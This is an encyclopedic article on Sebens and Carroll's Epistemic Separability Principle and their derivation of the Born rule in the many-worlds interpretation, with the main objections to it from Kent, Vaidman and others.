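# Sebens and Carroll's Epistemic Separability Principle and self-locating probability in the many-worlds interpretation

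## Probability in many worlds and the observer who has not yet looked

The Epistemic Separability Principle is a rule about rational belief that the philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll proposed in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015). Roughly, someone who cannot tell which of several identical observers they are should assign a probability to being each one without regard to what is happening elsewhere in the universe. They used the principle to derive the Born rule, the formula for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics, within the many-worlds interpretation, where it is hard to see how there could be probabilities at all.

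Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a quantum state, or wave function, which assigns each possible measurement result a complex number called an amplitude. David Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that the state has two roles. While nobody disturbs the system, the state changes deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures the system, the Born rule gives each result a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so a result with amplitude 1/√2 has probability 1/2.

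It would be natural to take the state for a summary of what the experimenter does not know, with the real facts hidden underneath. Interference rules out the simple version of that idea. If atoms fly at a barrier with two slits, the wave function at a screen behind the barrier is a sum, ψ₁ + ψ₂, with one part for each slit, and the Born rule gives

probability = |ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + a cross term.

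If each atom went through one slit or the other, there would be no cross term. But there is a cross term, and at some places on the screen it is negative, so fewer atoms land there than we would expect from adding the results for each slit alone.

Textbooks add a further step, collapse, in which a measurement removes all but one component of the state. Hugh Everett left that step out in 1957. If the Schrödinger equation always holds, it applies to measuring devices and people too, so a device that measures a superposition (a sum of different states) ends up in a superposition of having recorded each result. Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation take this literally. They hold that there is one universal wave function, which never collapses, and that every result occurs, each in its own branch or "world" with its own version of the experimenter. According to Blackshaw and Franklin's *Everettian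 Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), many-worlds is by a clear margin the most popular realist interpretation among physicists surveyed.

In the many-worlds interpretation, every result of a measurement occurs, which makes the Born rule hard to make sense of. Blackshaw and Franklin distinguish an "incoherence problem" from a "quantitative problem". The incoherence problem is that there seems to be nothing for probabilities to be about, since an experimenter who knows that every result will occur should apparently give each of them probability 1. Determinism alone does not create this problem. A gambler can assign odds to a die whose fall the laws of physics have already fixed, because only one face will come up and the gambler does not know which. The quantitative problem is to explain why the probabilities, if there are any, equal the squared amplitudes rather than some other numbers.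 Without a solution to the quantitative problem, the interpretation makes no testable statistical predictions.

The best-known answer comes from Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch. They asked how a rational person should bet when every payoff will go to one of that person's successors, and argued from axioms of decision theory that the person must weight the payoffs by squared amplitude. Critics dispute the axioms, including the requirement that a rational person be indifferent to branching as such. Sebens and Carroll looked for a derivation based on belief instead of betting.

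### Alice measures a spin

Their standard example is a measurement of spin, a property of particles that has only two possible results, "up" and "down", along any chosen axis. Alice prepares a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down along the vertical axis and then measures it along that axis. Write E₀ for the state of everything other than Alice, her detector and the particle. Before the measurement the universal wave function is

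Ψ(before) = |Alice ready⟩ |detector ready⟩ (1/√2)(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩) |E₀⟩.

After Alice has looked, it is

Ψ(after) = (1/√2) |Alice saw up⟩ |detector up⟩ |↑⟩ |E₁⟩ + (1/√2) |Alice saw down⟩ |detector down⟩ |↓⟩ |E₂⟩.

One term contains an Alice who saw up, and another contains an Alice who saw down. Each had an ordinary experience, and no term contains an Alice who saw both results.

Both terms are still part of one wave function, however, and in principle they could interfere as the paths through the two slits do. In practice, decoherence prevents this. A detector that reads "up" scatters light and air molecules a little differently from one that reads "down", and the difference soon leaves countless traces in the surroundings. The environment states E₁ and E₂ therefore have almost no overlap, and this remains true over time. Each term then evolves as if the other did not exist, so physicists can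 treat the two as separate branches.

The reduced density matrix describes one part of a system after averaging over, or "tracing out", the rest. For Alice, her detector and the particle, it can be written as a grid of four numbers. The two on the diagonal are the squared amplitudes for up and down, and the two off the diagonal express how far up and down can still interfere. Before the measurement, all four numbers are 1/2. Afterwards, the diagonal entries are still 1/2, but each off-diagonal entry is 1/2 multiplied by the overlap of E₁ and E₂, which is very nearly zero. At this point the diagonal entries are only the weights of two branches that both exist, although the matrix looks just like a table of probabilities.

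### Waking in one of two rooms

Before the measurement, Alice may know the whole wave function, and therefore everything that will happen. She cannot sensibly ask which result she will get, because she will have one successor who sees up and another who sees down, with equal claim to be her.

The physicist Lev Vaidman placed the observer's ignorance after the measurement. In his 1998 thought experiment, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill and sleeps through a quantum measurement. Assistants carry the sleeper to room A if the result is A and to room B if the result is B. Both results occur, on different branches, so someone wakes up in each room. Before opening their eyes, each is asked, "In which room are you?" The question has a definite answer, but neither person knows it, even with complete knowledge of the universal wave function. This is self-locating uncertainty, or uncertainty about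 one's own place in the universe.

Vaidman tells the story this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026). In the preprint of Vaidman's original paper, *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, the sleeper is a neutron with a mind, which wakes up inside one of two detectors. This version makes it easier to see that no outsider can share the sleeper's ignorance. The neutron can pick itself out without knowing where it is, but an outsider can pick out a neutron only by its location, and the probability that the neutron in the first detector is in the first detector is 1.

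Self-locating uncertainty arises after the measurement, but experimenters want probabilities beforehand. Vaidman defines the probability of a result, for a person about to measure, as the credence (degree of belief) each successor will have, on waking and before learning the result, that they are in a branch where it occurred. The successors all have the same information, so they should all have the same credence.

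Vaidman set the values of the probabilities by postulate. He defined the "measure of existence" of a world as the squared size of its amplitude in the universal wave function. If a world of measure μ splits, the probability of finding oneself in a resulting world of measure μᵢ is μᵢ/μ. Nobody can feel their own measure of existence, since life in a world of tiny measure is just as vivid as in any other and, on Vaidman's view, just as real. He also conceded to critics that the existence of many worlds does not help derive the quantum law of probability, but added that no other interpretation does better. The sleeping pill thought experiment therefore addressed the incoherence problem but did not solve the quantitative problem.

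Sebens and Carroll wanted to derive the number, and they wanted to do without the pill. Vaidman had already called it "hardly necessary", because a typical measurement produces different macroscopic states before anyone becomes aware of the result. Carroll and Sebens (2014), in *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, spell out the sequence. The particle interacts with the apparatus; the apparatus, a large object, rapidly becomes entangled with its environment, so that neither any longer has a separate state of its own; and only then does the observer take in the result. Just before that last step the state is, with the numerical factors left out,

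|observer ready⟩ |↑⟩ |apparatus up⟩ |E₁⟩ + |observer ready⟩ |↓⟩ |apparatus down⟩ |E₂⟩.

The wave function has branched, and the observer is in exactly the same condition on both branches.

Sebens and Carroll call this the post-measurement, pre-observation period, and they hold that every real measurement includes one. Any realistic apparatus at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought, at least a billion billion times as long. Looking at the particle with the naked eye would not eliminate this period, because the observer's eyes would decohere about as fast as the apparatus.

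Wallace had pointed out that nobody can do much reasoning in a few hundredths of a second. Sebens and Carroll answer that there is still a fact about what the observer ought to have believed during that time, and that the observer can work it out later. They also assume that the observer has already split into two at this stage, though nothing in the observer has changed. Vaidman (2025) denies that the observer has already split in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*.

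### Counting copies

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) had already proposed a rule for people who do not know which of several copies they are. In his example, Dr Evil, safe in a battle station on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. Its members have built a replica of his station containing a duplicate of him, Dup, whose experiences always match his, including reading this message. They will torture Dup unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should now be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and that he ought to surrender.

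The general principle, Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time in it marked as "me, now". Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked people cannot tell their situations apart. Without the restriction to a single possible world, everyone would have to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat with the same experiences, which Elga regards as absurd.

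Elga defends the principle with a thought experiment in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and does not affect the duplication. Al knows the plan in advance. On waking, he should give heads a credence of 10%. If he then learned that he was Al, he should stay at 10%, because the toss has no bearing on who he is. He should also stay at 10% if he learned instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga admits that this last claim is the controversial one. To support it, he imagines that the researchers let only Al wake after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up has no more evidence about the coin than Al had the night before.

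Al's credence in heads is the same whether he considers only "Al and heads" and "Al and tails" or only "Al and heads" and "duplicate and tails". The two tails possibilities must therefore be equally likely, at 45% each. "Al and heads" then has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads", so Al should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Carroll and Sebens point out that one step in this argument, that a coin toss elsewhere is irrelevant to whether one is the original or the copy, already contains the idea behind their own principle.

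Under the version of Indifference that Sebens and Carroll use, if a universe contains N copies of an observer in the same internal state, and a hypothesis is true of n of them, each copy should give the hypothesis a credence of n/N. An observer who has not yet looked has one copy on each branch, and no copy can detect the amplitude of its branch. Indifference therefore leads to branch counting, which gives every branch the same credence. Bryce DeWitt argued along these lines in 1970 and Adrian Kent attacked the idea in 1990, according to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025); more recently, Simon Saunders has revived it in an altered form that gives equal probabilities only to branches of equal amplitude.

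Plain branch counting conflicts with experiment. When two branches have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, counting gives even odds, but real measurements do not come out that way. Because decoherence is a matter of degree, the number of branches with a given result also generally has no definite value, although their total weight very nearly does. Sebens and Carroll set this second problem aside because they think counting is wrong even where the branches can be counted, and they constructed an example to show it.

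They call the case Once-or-Twice. Alice and Bob each have a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down. A device measures Alice's particle. If the result is up, a second device measures Bob's particle; if it is down, Bob's particle is left alone. Bob watches throughout, and Alice does not look. At the end there are three branches:

| Alice's particle | Bob's particle | Amplitude | Credence by the Born rule | Credence by counting |
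|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| up | down | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| down | not measured | 1/√2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Alice should give "down" a credence of 1/2 by the Born rule but 1/3 by counting. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that if Indifference governed such cases, the data that physicists cite in support of quantum mechanics would have refuted the many-worlds interpretation.

Their diagnosis focuses on the moment between the two measurements, when there are only two branches. If Alice counts branches, she should then give "down" a credence of 1/2, which agrees with the Born rule. When the second device measures Bob's particle, one of the branches becomes two, and her credence has to fall to 1/3. Wallace had objected that this fall is an inconsistency over time. Sebens and Carroll disagree, because Indifference often produces such shifts in cases where they see nothing wrong.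 For example, Al goes to bed certain that he is Al and wakes up with a credence of only 1/2 that he is.

Sebens and Carroll object to Indifference here because measuring Bob's particle does nothing to Alice, her particle or her detector. The reduced density matrix of Alice and her detector is the same before and after that measurement, with a weight of 1/2 on "Alice ready, detector up" and 1/2 on "Alice ready, detector down". Alice knows she is in one of these two parts and is trying to work out which. In the many-worlds interpretation, an event that affects only her surroundings can create another copy of her without changing her own physical state, which could not happen in classical physics. Indifference therefore conflicts with the conviction that such an event should not change her opinion about her own detector. They keep this conviction and give up Indifference as a universal rule.

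## Sebens and Carroll's derivation of the Born rule

The conviction that Sebens and Carroll kept is easy to share when nothing quantum is involved. Dr Evil's credence that he is on the moon should not depend on events on Neptune or deep inside the Earth. In the blog post *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, Carroll says that somebody moving rocks around on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy should not change the odds anyone gives to a result in their own laboratory. He argues that if people had to know the state of the whole universe to assign credences locally, the rest of the world would not really be separate from them. Anyone persuaded by Elga's argument for Indifference already accepts something close to this conviction.

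Distant events do matter in two kinds of cases. If the Earth's core causes an earthquake, Dup feels it and Dr Evil does not, so their experiences no longer match. If somebody builds another replica on Neptune, with another duplicate inside, then for all Dr Evil knows, he is on Neptune.

Sebens and Carroll state the Epistemic Separability Principle (ESP) so as to leave out both. Take a universe U and a finite set S of its subsystems, such that every copy of an agent (everyone in the same internal state) is inside one of them. Let X be one of these subsystems. The credence the agent should give to being in X is then the same in every possible universe that contains the subsystems S in exactly the same states and contains no copies of the agent outside them:

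P(X | U) = P(X | S).

For Dr Evil, S consists of the lunar station and the replica on Earth, and everything else may vary. The condition about copies elsewhere is needed because credences must sum to 1. Suppose Dr Evil assigns a credence of 1/2 to being on the moon and 1/2 to being on Earth, and then another replica is built on Neptune. If ESP still applied to the two original locations, he would have to keep both credences at 1/2, leaving none for being on Neptune.

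To use ESP in quantum mechanics, we need to decide what counts as the state of a subsystem. Sebens and Carroll set two conditions. The states of all the subsystems, together with the facts about how they are connected, must determine the state of the whole, and each subsystem's state must determine how it will evolve while nothing else acts on it. In classical physics, the positions of particles alone would fail the second condition, because their future also depends on their velocities. In quantum mechanics, the reduced density matrix meets both conditions. After decoherence, Sebens and Carroll also treat each branch of a reduced density matrix as a subsystem, with its weight as part of its state.

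Before Alice looks, the places where she might be are the branches of ρ_AD, the reduced density matrix of herself and her detector, with one branch for each recorded result. Any two universal wave functions with the same ρ_AD agree about all of these branches. Her credence in a result Oᵢ should therefore depend on ρ_AD and on nothing else in the universal wave function Ψ. This is the quantum version of the principle, ESP-QM:

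P(Oᵢ | Ψ) = P(Oᵢ | ρ_AD).

One branch of ρ_AD can correspond to many branches of the universal wave function. In Once-or-Twice, for example, Alice's "up" branch covers both results Bob might have seen. Alice can therefore apply ESP-QM without knowing how many branches there are, or even whether their number is definite. Bob's measurement adds a copy of Alice, but every copy is still in some branch of ρ_AD, and Alice does not have to give any of them a credence of zero. Sebens and Carroll consider ESP-QM well motivated but not beyond doubt, so they call their derivation provisional.

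### Two displays

Suppose that Alice's particle has equal amplitudes for up and down. One display, D1, shows the result as ↑ or ↓. Another display, D2, shows ♥ or ♦, and an engineer can connect it to the measuring device in either of two ways:

| Wiring of D2 | Branch with ↑ (weight 1/2) | Branch with ↓ (weight 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | ♥ | ♦ |
| Crossed | ♦ | ♥ |

With the straight wiring, the universal wave function just after the measurement is

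Ψ(straight) = (1/√2) |Alice ready⟩ |↑⟩ |♥⟩ |E₁⟩ + (1/√2) |Alice ready⟩ |↓⟩ |♦⟩ |E₂⟩,

where the arrows include the particle as well as D1. The crossed wiring exchanges ♥ and ♦. Alice has looked at neither display. The proof compares her credences under the two wirings.

1. Take Alice and D1 as the system and everything else, including D2, as the environment. The reduced density matrix has a weight of 1/2 on ↑ and 1/2 on ↓ under both wirings. By ESP-QM, P(↓ | straight) = P(↓ | crossed).
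2. Take Alice and D2 as the system, so that D1 belongs to the environment. The reduced density matrix has a weight of 1/2 on ♥ and 1/2 on ♦ under both wirings. By ESP-QM, P(♥ | straight) = P(♥ | crossed).
3. Under the straight wiring, ♥ and ↑ are on the same branch, so P(↑ | straight) = P(♥ | straight). Under the crossed wiring, ♥ and ↓ are on the same branch, so P(♥ | crossed) = P(↓ | crossed).

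Together these give

P(↑ | straight) = P(♥ | straight) = P(♥ | crossed) = P(↓ | crossed) = P(↓ | straight).

Up and down are the only possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/2. By ESP-QM, Alice should assign the same probabilities whenever the reduced density matrix for herself and D1 has these weights, even if D2 does not exist.

Branch counting also gives 1/2 here, but the proof depends on the amplitudes, not the number of branches. If ↑ had a weight of 2/3, ♥ would have a weight of 2/3 under the straight wiring and 1/3 under the crossed wiring. The reduced density matrices for Alice and D2 would then differ between the two wirings, so the comparison in step 2 would fail.

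### Unequal amplitudes

Now let the particle have a weight of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. Sebens and Carroll add two displays, D2 and D3, and arrange matters so that "up" covers two branches of equal weight. A device might do this by measuring another particle whenever the result is up, for instance. They then compare two arrangements of the symbols:

| Branch (weight 1/3 each) | Spread: D1, D2, D3 | Bunched: D1, D2, D3 |
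|---|---|---|
| 1 | ↑ ♦ ♣ | ↑ ♥ ♣ |
| 2 | ↑ ♥ ♠ | ↑ ♥ ♣ |
| 3 | ↓ ♥ ♣ | ↓ ♦ ♠ |

The symbols to watch are ↓, ♦ and ♠. In both arrangements, each of them appears on exactly one branch, with a weight of 1/3. The reduced density matrix for Alice and any single display is therefore the same in both, and ESP-QM gives

P(↓ | spread) = P(↓ | bunched),
P(♦ | spread) = P(♦ | bunched),
P(♠ | spread) = P(♠ | bunched).

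In the bunched arrangement, all three symbols are on branch 3, so the three probabilities on the right are equal, and therefore so are the three on the left. In the spread arrangement, the symbols are on three different branches, and there are no others, so each branch has a probability of 1/3. "Up" occurs on two of them, so its probability is 2/3. By ESP-QM, the same result holds for every measurement with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, including an ordinary one with a single display and only two branches.

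The same argument works for any number N of equal branches. Alice imagines N extra displays, each with a usual symbol and an odd one. In one arrangement, display 1 shows its odd symbol only on branch 1, display 2 only on branch 2, and so on. In the other, all the odd symbols are on a single branch. Chua and Chen (2023), in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, call these arrangements "Diagonalization" and "Same-Branch". The reasoning about ↓, ♦ and ♠ then gives every branch a probability of 1/N.

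That leaves the task of turning unequal branches into equal ones. Suppose the weights are fractions with a common denominator M, so that result k has weight mₖ/M. A suitable change to the environment replaces its state on branch k with an equal superposition of mₖ different states:

|Eₖ⟩ → (1/√mₖ) (|Eₖ,₁⟩ + |Eₖ,₂⟩ + … ), with mₖ terms in the bracket.

The original branch for result k had an amplitude of size √(mₖ/M). Each of the new branches that replace it has an amplitude of size √(mₖ/M) × 1/√mₖ = 1/√M, which is the same for every result. The change affects only the environment and leaves ρ_AD as it was, so Alice's credences must stay the same. Of the M equal-amplitude branches, mₖ show result k, so its probability is mₖ/M, as the Born rule states.

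The square in the Born rule comes from Pythagoras's theorem. Quantum states are vectors, and m perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √m, so the number of equal pieces in a branch is proportional to the square of its amplitude. Carroll and Sebens remark that the Born rule is in this sense "simply a matter of counting", provided that one counts pieces of equal amplitude.

No finite number of equal branches can reproduce an irrational weight such as 1/√2, so Sebens and Carroll assume that probabilities vary continuously with the amplitudes. Wave functions with rational weights come arbitrarily close to any wave function, so the Born rule then holds for irrational weights as well. This extra assumption is mild, and they could probably do without it. Deutsch's derivation from betting, as Chua and Chen describe it, bounds the value of a bet above and below by rational numbers,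 and something similar should work for credences. A branch of weight 1/√2, or about 0.707, contains a piece of weight exactly 7/10, and Alice must be at least as confident of being on the branch as of being in that piece.

### The debt to Zurek

Much of this mathematics comes from the physicist Wojciech Zurek, including the division of unequal branches into equal ones. In *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance*, Zurek considers a system entangled with its environment, for example in the state (1/√2)(|↑⟩|E₁⟩ + |↓⟩|E₂⟩). If ↑ and ↓ are swapped in the system, swapping E₁ and E₂ in the environment restores the original state of the whole. Zurek calls this symmetry "envariance", short for environment-assisted invariance. An action on the environment alone does not change the state of the system, so the original swap cannot have changed it either. Up and down must therefore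 be equally probable. Again, this works only if the amplitudes are equal in size.

Carroll describes the argument as "a love child of Vaidman and Zurek, with Elga as midwife". He and Sebens add self-locating uncertainty to Zurek's approach, so their probabilities are about which branch an observer is on. Zurek instead describes an observer who does not know the outcome of a measurement they are about to make, and *Many Retrocausal Worlds* says it is unclear what Zurek's probabilities are.

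### Exchanging the laboratories

ESP alone does not determine how confident Dr Evil should be that he is on the moon. He could choose 90%, as long as he did not change his mind because of events elsewhere. Sebens and Carroll therefore strengthen the principle. According to Strong ESP, it is also irrelevant where and when each of the agent's possible locations lies. Dr Evil's confidence should be the same whether the philosophers build the replica in America, in Japan or on Mars. More controversially, Sebens and Carroll think it should also be the same if the philosophers are certain to build the replica next week, in which case he should begin to doubt what the date is.

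In symbols, let M_X(X) be the subsystem X after a rotation, a shift in space or a shift in time, and let U′ be a universe that contains all the relocated subsystems and no copies of the agent elsewhere. Then

P(X | U) = P(M_X(X) | U′).

Let X be the lunar station and Y the replica, and suppose we exchange them. If the two are physically identical, the exchange produces the universe we started with, so U′ is U and M_X(X) is Y. Therefore P(X | U) = P(Y | U), and Dr Evil should give each location a credence of 1/2. With more copies, we exchange them in pairs. Strong ESP therefore implies Indifference for copies that are physically identical, rather than merely identical in experience. Sebens and Carroll admit that such a quick proof may cast doubt on Strong ESP, but reply that Indifference was already plausible in these cases. That is fair, but it means that the proof gives little independent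 support to Indifference.

The strongest point in favour of the derivation is that its principle explains where Indifference stops applying. Two branches with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 are not in the same state, because the weight is part of the state, so exchanging them would not give the same universe back. Carroll concludes that two branches deserve equal credence if and only if their amplitudes are equal in size. Someone attached to Indifference may suspect that defenders of many worlds reject branch counting only because it gives the wrong numbers, and may reject Deutsch's and Wallace's axioms because they conflict with Indifference. Sebens and Carroll can offer that person a single principle that agrees with Indifference about Dr Evil and explains why the case of unequal branches is different.

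### Sleeping Beauty

An observer can also be uncertain about both the branch and the place or time within it. The standard test is a quantum version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original, which Carroll reviews in the blog post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. After tails, they wake her only on Monday. "Halfers" think she should give tails a credence of 1/2 on waking, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" think the three possible awakenings are equally likely, so she should give tails a credence of 1/3.

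In Two-Branch-Beauty, a spin measurement with equal amplitudes replaces the coin. "Up" leads to awakenings on Monday and Tuesday, with the memory loss in between, and "down" leads to one on Monday. The argument with two displays implies that Beauty should give "up and Monday" the same credence as "down and Monday". Strong ESP implies that she should give "up and Monday" the same credence as "up and Tuesday", if she is in the same physical state on both days. She should therefore give each of the three awakenings a credence of 1/3, and "up" a credence of 2/3.

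In Three-Branch-Beauty, nobody erases Beauty's memories. If the first result is up, the experimenters measure another particle with equal amplitudes for up and down, and they wake her on Monday if that particle is up or on Tuesday if it is down. If the first result is down, they wake her on Monday. Strong ESP allows Beauty to treat the Tuesday awakening as if it were on Monday, which gives the case the same structure as Once-or-Twice. Her credences should be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so her credence that the first result was up should be only 1/2.

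| Awakening | Two-Branch: weight of branch | Two-Branch: credence | Three-Branch: weight of branch | Three-Branch: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Up, Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Down, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both cases have three possible awakenings, two of them after "up". The answers differ because a quantum measurement divides the weight of a branch, while waking twice on the same branch does not. In Two-Branch-Beauty, the Monday and Tuesday awakenings after "up" each have the full weight of 1/2. In Three-Branch-Beauty, the extra measurement splits that weight between the two awakenings.

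Sebens and Carroll do not regard the 2/3 as a failure of the Born rule. The measurement itself gives even odds, and Beauty is also uncertain about which day it is. Carroll remarks that in the coin version, over many weeks, about half the tosses would land heads, but about two thirds of Beauty's awakenings would follow heads.

The general rule gives each observer Oᵢ among a set of identical observers a weight wᵢ = |ψᵢ|², where ψᵢ is the amplitude of the branch on which that observer lives. The probability of being that observer is the weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

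P(Oᵢ | U) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

The division is necessary because the weights don't always add up to 1. In Two-Branch-Beauty, they add up to 3/2. If all the observers are on one branch, the rule reduces to Indifference, and if each branch has one observer, it reduces to the Born rule. Berry Groisman, Na'ama Hallakoun and Vaidman had proposed essentially the same rule in 2013.

The rule also matters for cosmology, since a very large universe may contain many identical observers on a single branch. The physicist Don Page had shown that the textbook form of the Born rule does not give such observers a probability for their next measurement if their particles are in different states. Sebens and Carroll average the weights across the observers. If there are two identical observers on one branch, and "up" has a weight of 1/2 for one observer's particle and 1/4 for the other's, each should assign "up"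 a credence of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

If there are infinitely many observers, the sum of the weights may be infinite, in which case the rule assigns no probabilities. Sebens and Carroll consider a branch on which the number of observers grows over time as e^(ωt) while the amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt). The total weight is finite only if the squared amplitude falls faster than the number of observers grows, which requires γ > ω/2.

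Chua and Chen extend the derivation to a universe in a mixed state, described fundamentally by a density matrix with no underlying wave function. The same comparison of displays works there. They argue that a single notion of probability, the credence in being on a particular branch, can then replace both quantum probabilities and the classical probabilities that express ignorance of the universe's wave function.

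## Is there anything for the observer to be uncertain about?

Sebens and Carroll's derivation assumes that Alice has already split in two before she looks at the result. The mathematics does not settle whether she has. Just after the detector has recorded the result, we can write the universal wave function as

(1/√2) |Alice ready⟩ ( |detector up⟩ |↑⟩ |E₁⟩ + |detector down⟩ |↓⟩ |E₂⟩ )

or, if we multiply out the bracket, as

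(1/√2) |Alice ready⟩ |detector up⟩ |↑⟩ |E₁⟩ + (1/√2) |Alice ready⟩ |detector down⟩ |↓⟩ |E₂⟩.

These are the same state, just as a(b + c) is the same number as ab + ac. But the first form suggests one Alice beside a detector that has branched, and the second suggests two Alices in identical condition, one on each branch. If there is only one Alice, she is no more on the "up" branch than on the "down" branch, so "Which branch am I on?" has no answer that she could fail to know.

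### One Alice or two

On the local view of branching, an object or observer splits only when its own state begins to differ between branches, so Alice splits when the result reaches her. On the global view, every object and observer splits whenever any part of the wave function branches. Sebens and Carroll adopt the global view, which they say Vaidman shares and Wallace opposes.

Sebens and Carroll's main reason for treating branching as global is that local branching depends on how we divide the world into objects. A tiny piece of the detector may stay in the same state whatever the result. It seems to have branched if we treat it as part of the detector, but not if we treat it as a separate object, and they think whether it has branched should not depend on that choice. They add that the two Alices will soon evolve independently, so it makes sense for Alice to distinguish between them already.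 On this view, people on Earth are almost certainly branching all the time because of events in the Andromeda galaxy. Sebens and Carroll find this odd but harmless, since nobody could notice it.

Adrian Kent, a long-standing critic of many worlds, objects in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) that the two copies of the observer's symbol are so far only notation. On the one-observer reading, somebody who has not interacted with the particle, the apparatus or the environment is not uncertain about them. Kent considers this coherent, and much simpler and more natural than the alternative. The argument about the detector's tiny piece does not refute this reading, because a defender of local branching can say that the detector has branched and the piece has not, much as a car can have a dent although its spare wheel does not.

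Vaidman turned out to agree with Kent on this point. McQueen and Vaidman (2018), in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*, describe a professor who asks a student to measure a spin, write the result in a notebook and leave the notebook, closed, on the professor's desk. They consider three versions:

| What the student does | Professors | Uncertainty about the result |
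|---|---|---|
| Leaves the notebook in the same position after either result | One, who belongs to both worlds | Absent: the question has no answer |
| Leaves it straight after "up" and at an angle after "down" | Two, who see different things but do not know the code | "Tainted": knowing the full quantum state would remove it |
| Leaves it in the same position, but after "down" gently rotates the whole building with the professor inside | Two, who cannot perceive any difference | "Clean": it survives full knowledge of the quantum state |

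The sleeping pill also produces clear-cut uncertainty, because the sleeper's body ends up in different places. In the first version, McQueen and Vaidman still say there are two worlds, because the notebook has different ink marks in each. Vaidman does not think that an observer unaffected by the result splits along with the world, but his view that there are two worlds may be why others say he believes in global branching.

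This defence of self-locating uncertainty therefore does not help Sebens and Carroll. In every state that their proof uses, Alice is in the same condition on both branches, so McQueen and Vaidman classify her uncertainty as absent. Nor can we repair the proof by letting her body differ slightly between the branches. Call her two conditions Alice₁ (with ↑) and Alice₂ (with ↓). The proof requires the reduced density matrix of Alice and the additional display to be the same under both wirings, but now it is not:

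| Wiring | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Alice₁, ♥ | Alice₂, ♦ |
| Crossed | Alice₁, ♦ | Alice₂, ♥ |

ESP-QM no longer constrains how her credence in ♥ under one wiring relates to her credence under the other. Sebens and Carroll's point that Alice's eyes decohere long before she can have a thought runs into the same difficulty. If Alice is her cognitive system and not her eyes, she has not yet branched. If her eyes are part of her, there are two Alices, but they are in different physical states.

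The proof therefore needs global branching. McQueen and Vaidman call it ad hoc because they see no reason for it except that it makes the proof work. They also ask why an observer should believe that distant events are irrelevant to her credences if those events can split her in two. Sebens and Carroll can reply, as they do about Once-or-Twice, that a new copy of Alice need not mean any change in her or her detector. But this reply assumes global branching, and they leave a fuller defence of global branching to future work.

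### Are there facts about branches?

Kent next objects that physicists choose how to divide the wave function into branches. Many incompatible divisions are possible, and in realistic cases none gives a definite number of branches or observers. Alice's uncertainty is supposed to be ignorance of a fact, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary mathematical choice could create that fact.

Sebens and Carroll agree that branching is partly subjective, and compare it to choosing how finely to describe a gas in statistical mechanics. But their principle does not need a definite number of branches, and they expect different reasonable divisions to give nearly the same probabilities. Kent replies that "the detector registered up" must still mean "the detector registered up on my branch", since it certainly registered up on some branch. However, "my branch" can be meaningful even if the number of branches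 is vague. A lost traveller can wonder whether they are in France or Spain even if neither country contains a definite number of places.

Kent's objection has more force when the choice concerns whether there are two Alices at all. Sebens and Carroll say that she is "allowed" to distinguish between her two copies. This does not show that there is a fact about which copy she is, so they have not answered this part of the objection.

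Branches can also recombine in principle. Kent asks whether two observers merge if one interaction splits an observer and a later one reverses the split, and what happens to an observer when decoherence is only partial. Sebens and Carroll can reply that they recognise branches only where the environment states have almost no overlap, now or later. With an ordinary detector, reversal is so unlikely that the question hardly matters. But this criterion makes the number of Alices today depend on what happens to the environment later, and Sebens and Carroll do not say how much decoherence is needed for one observer to become two.

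### Splitting at a distance

According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Kent therefore asks in which reference frame the split would be instant if a measurement in Andromeda split Alice instantly. The splitting might instead spread at the speed of light, or Alice might have been many people since birth, each destined to see a particular series of results. Kent finds none of these options attractive.

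Sebens and Carroll suggest that the number of copies of an observer may depend on the reference frame, but that the probabilities do not. The probabilities depend only on the reduced density matrix of the observer and detector, which nothing done in Andromeda changes. Ney's *Branching (Almost) Everywhere and All at Once* (2024) defends global branching in more detail. If someone marries your brother while you are far away, you become their in-law at once, before any signal reaches you. Ney argues that worlds, like in-laws, are not part of fundamental physics, so a distant measurement can put you in two worlds without acting on you.

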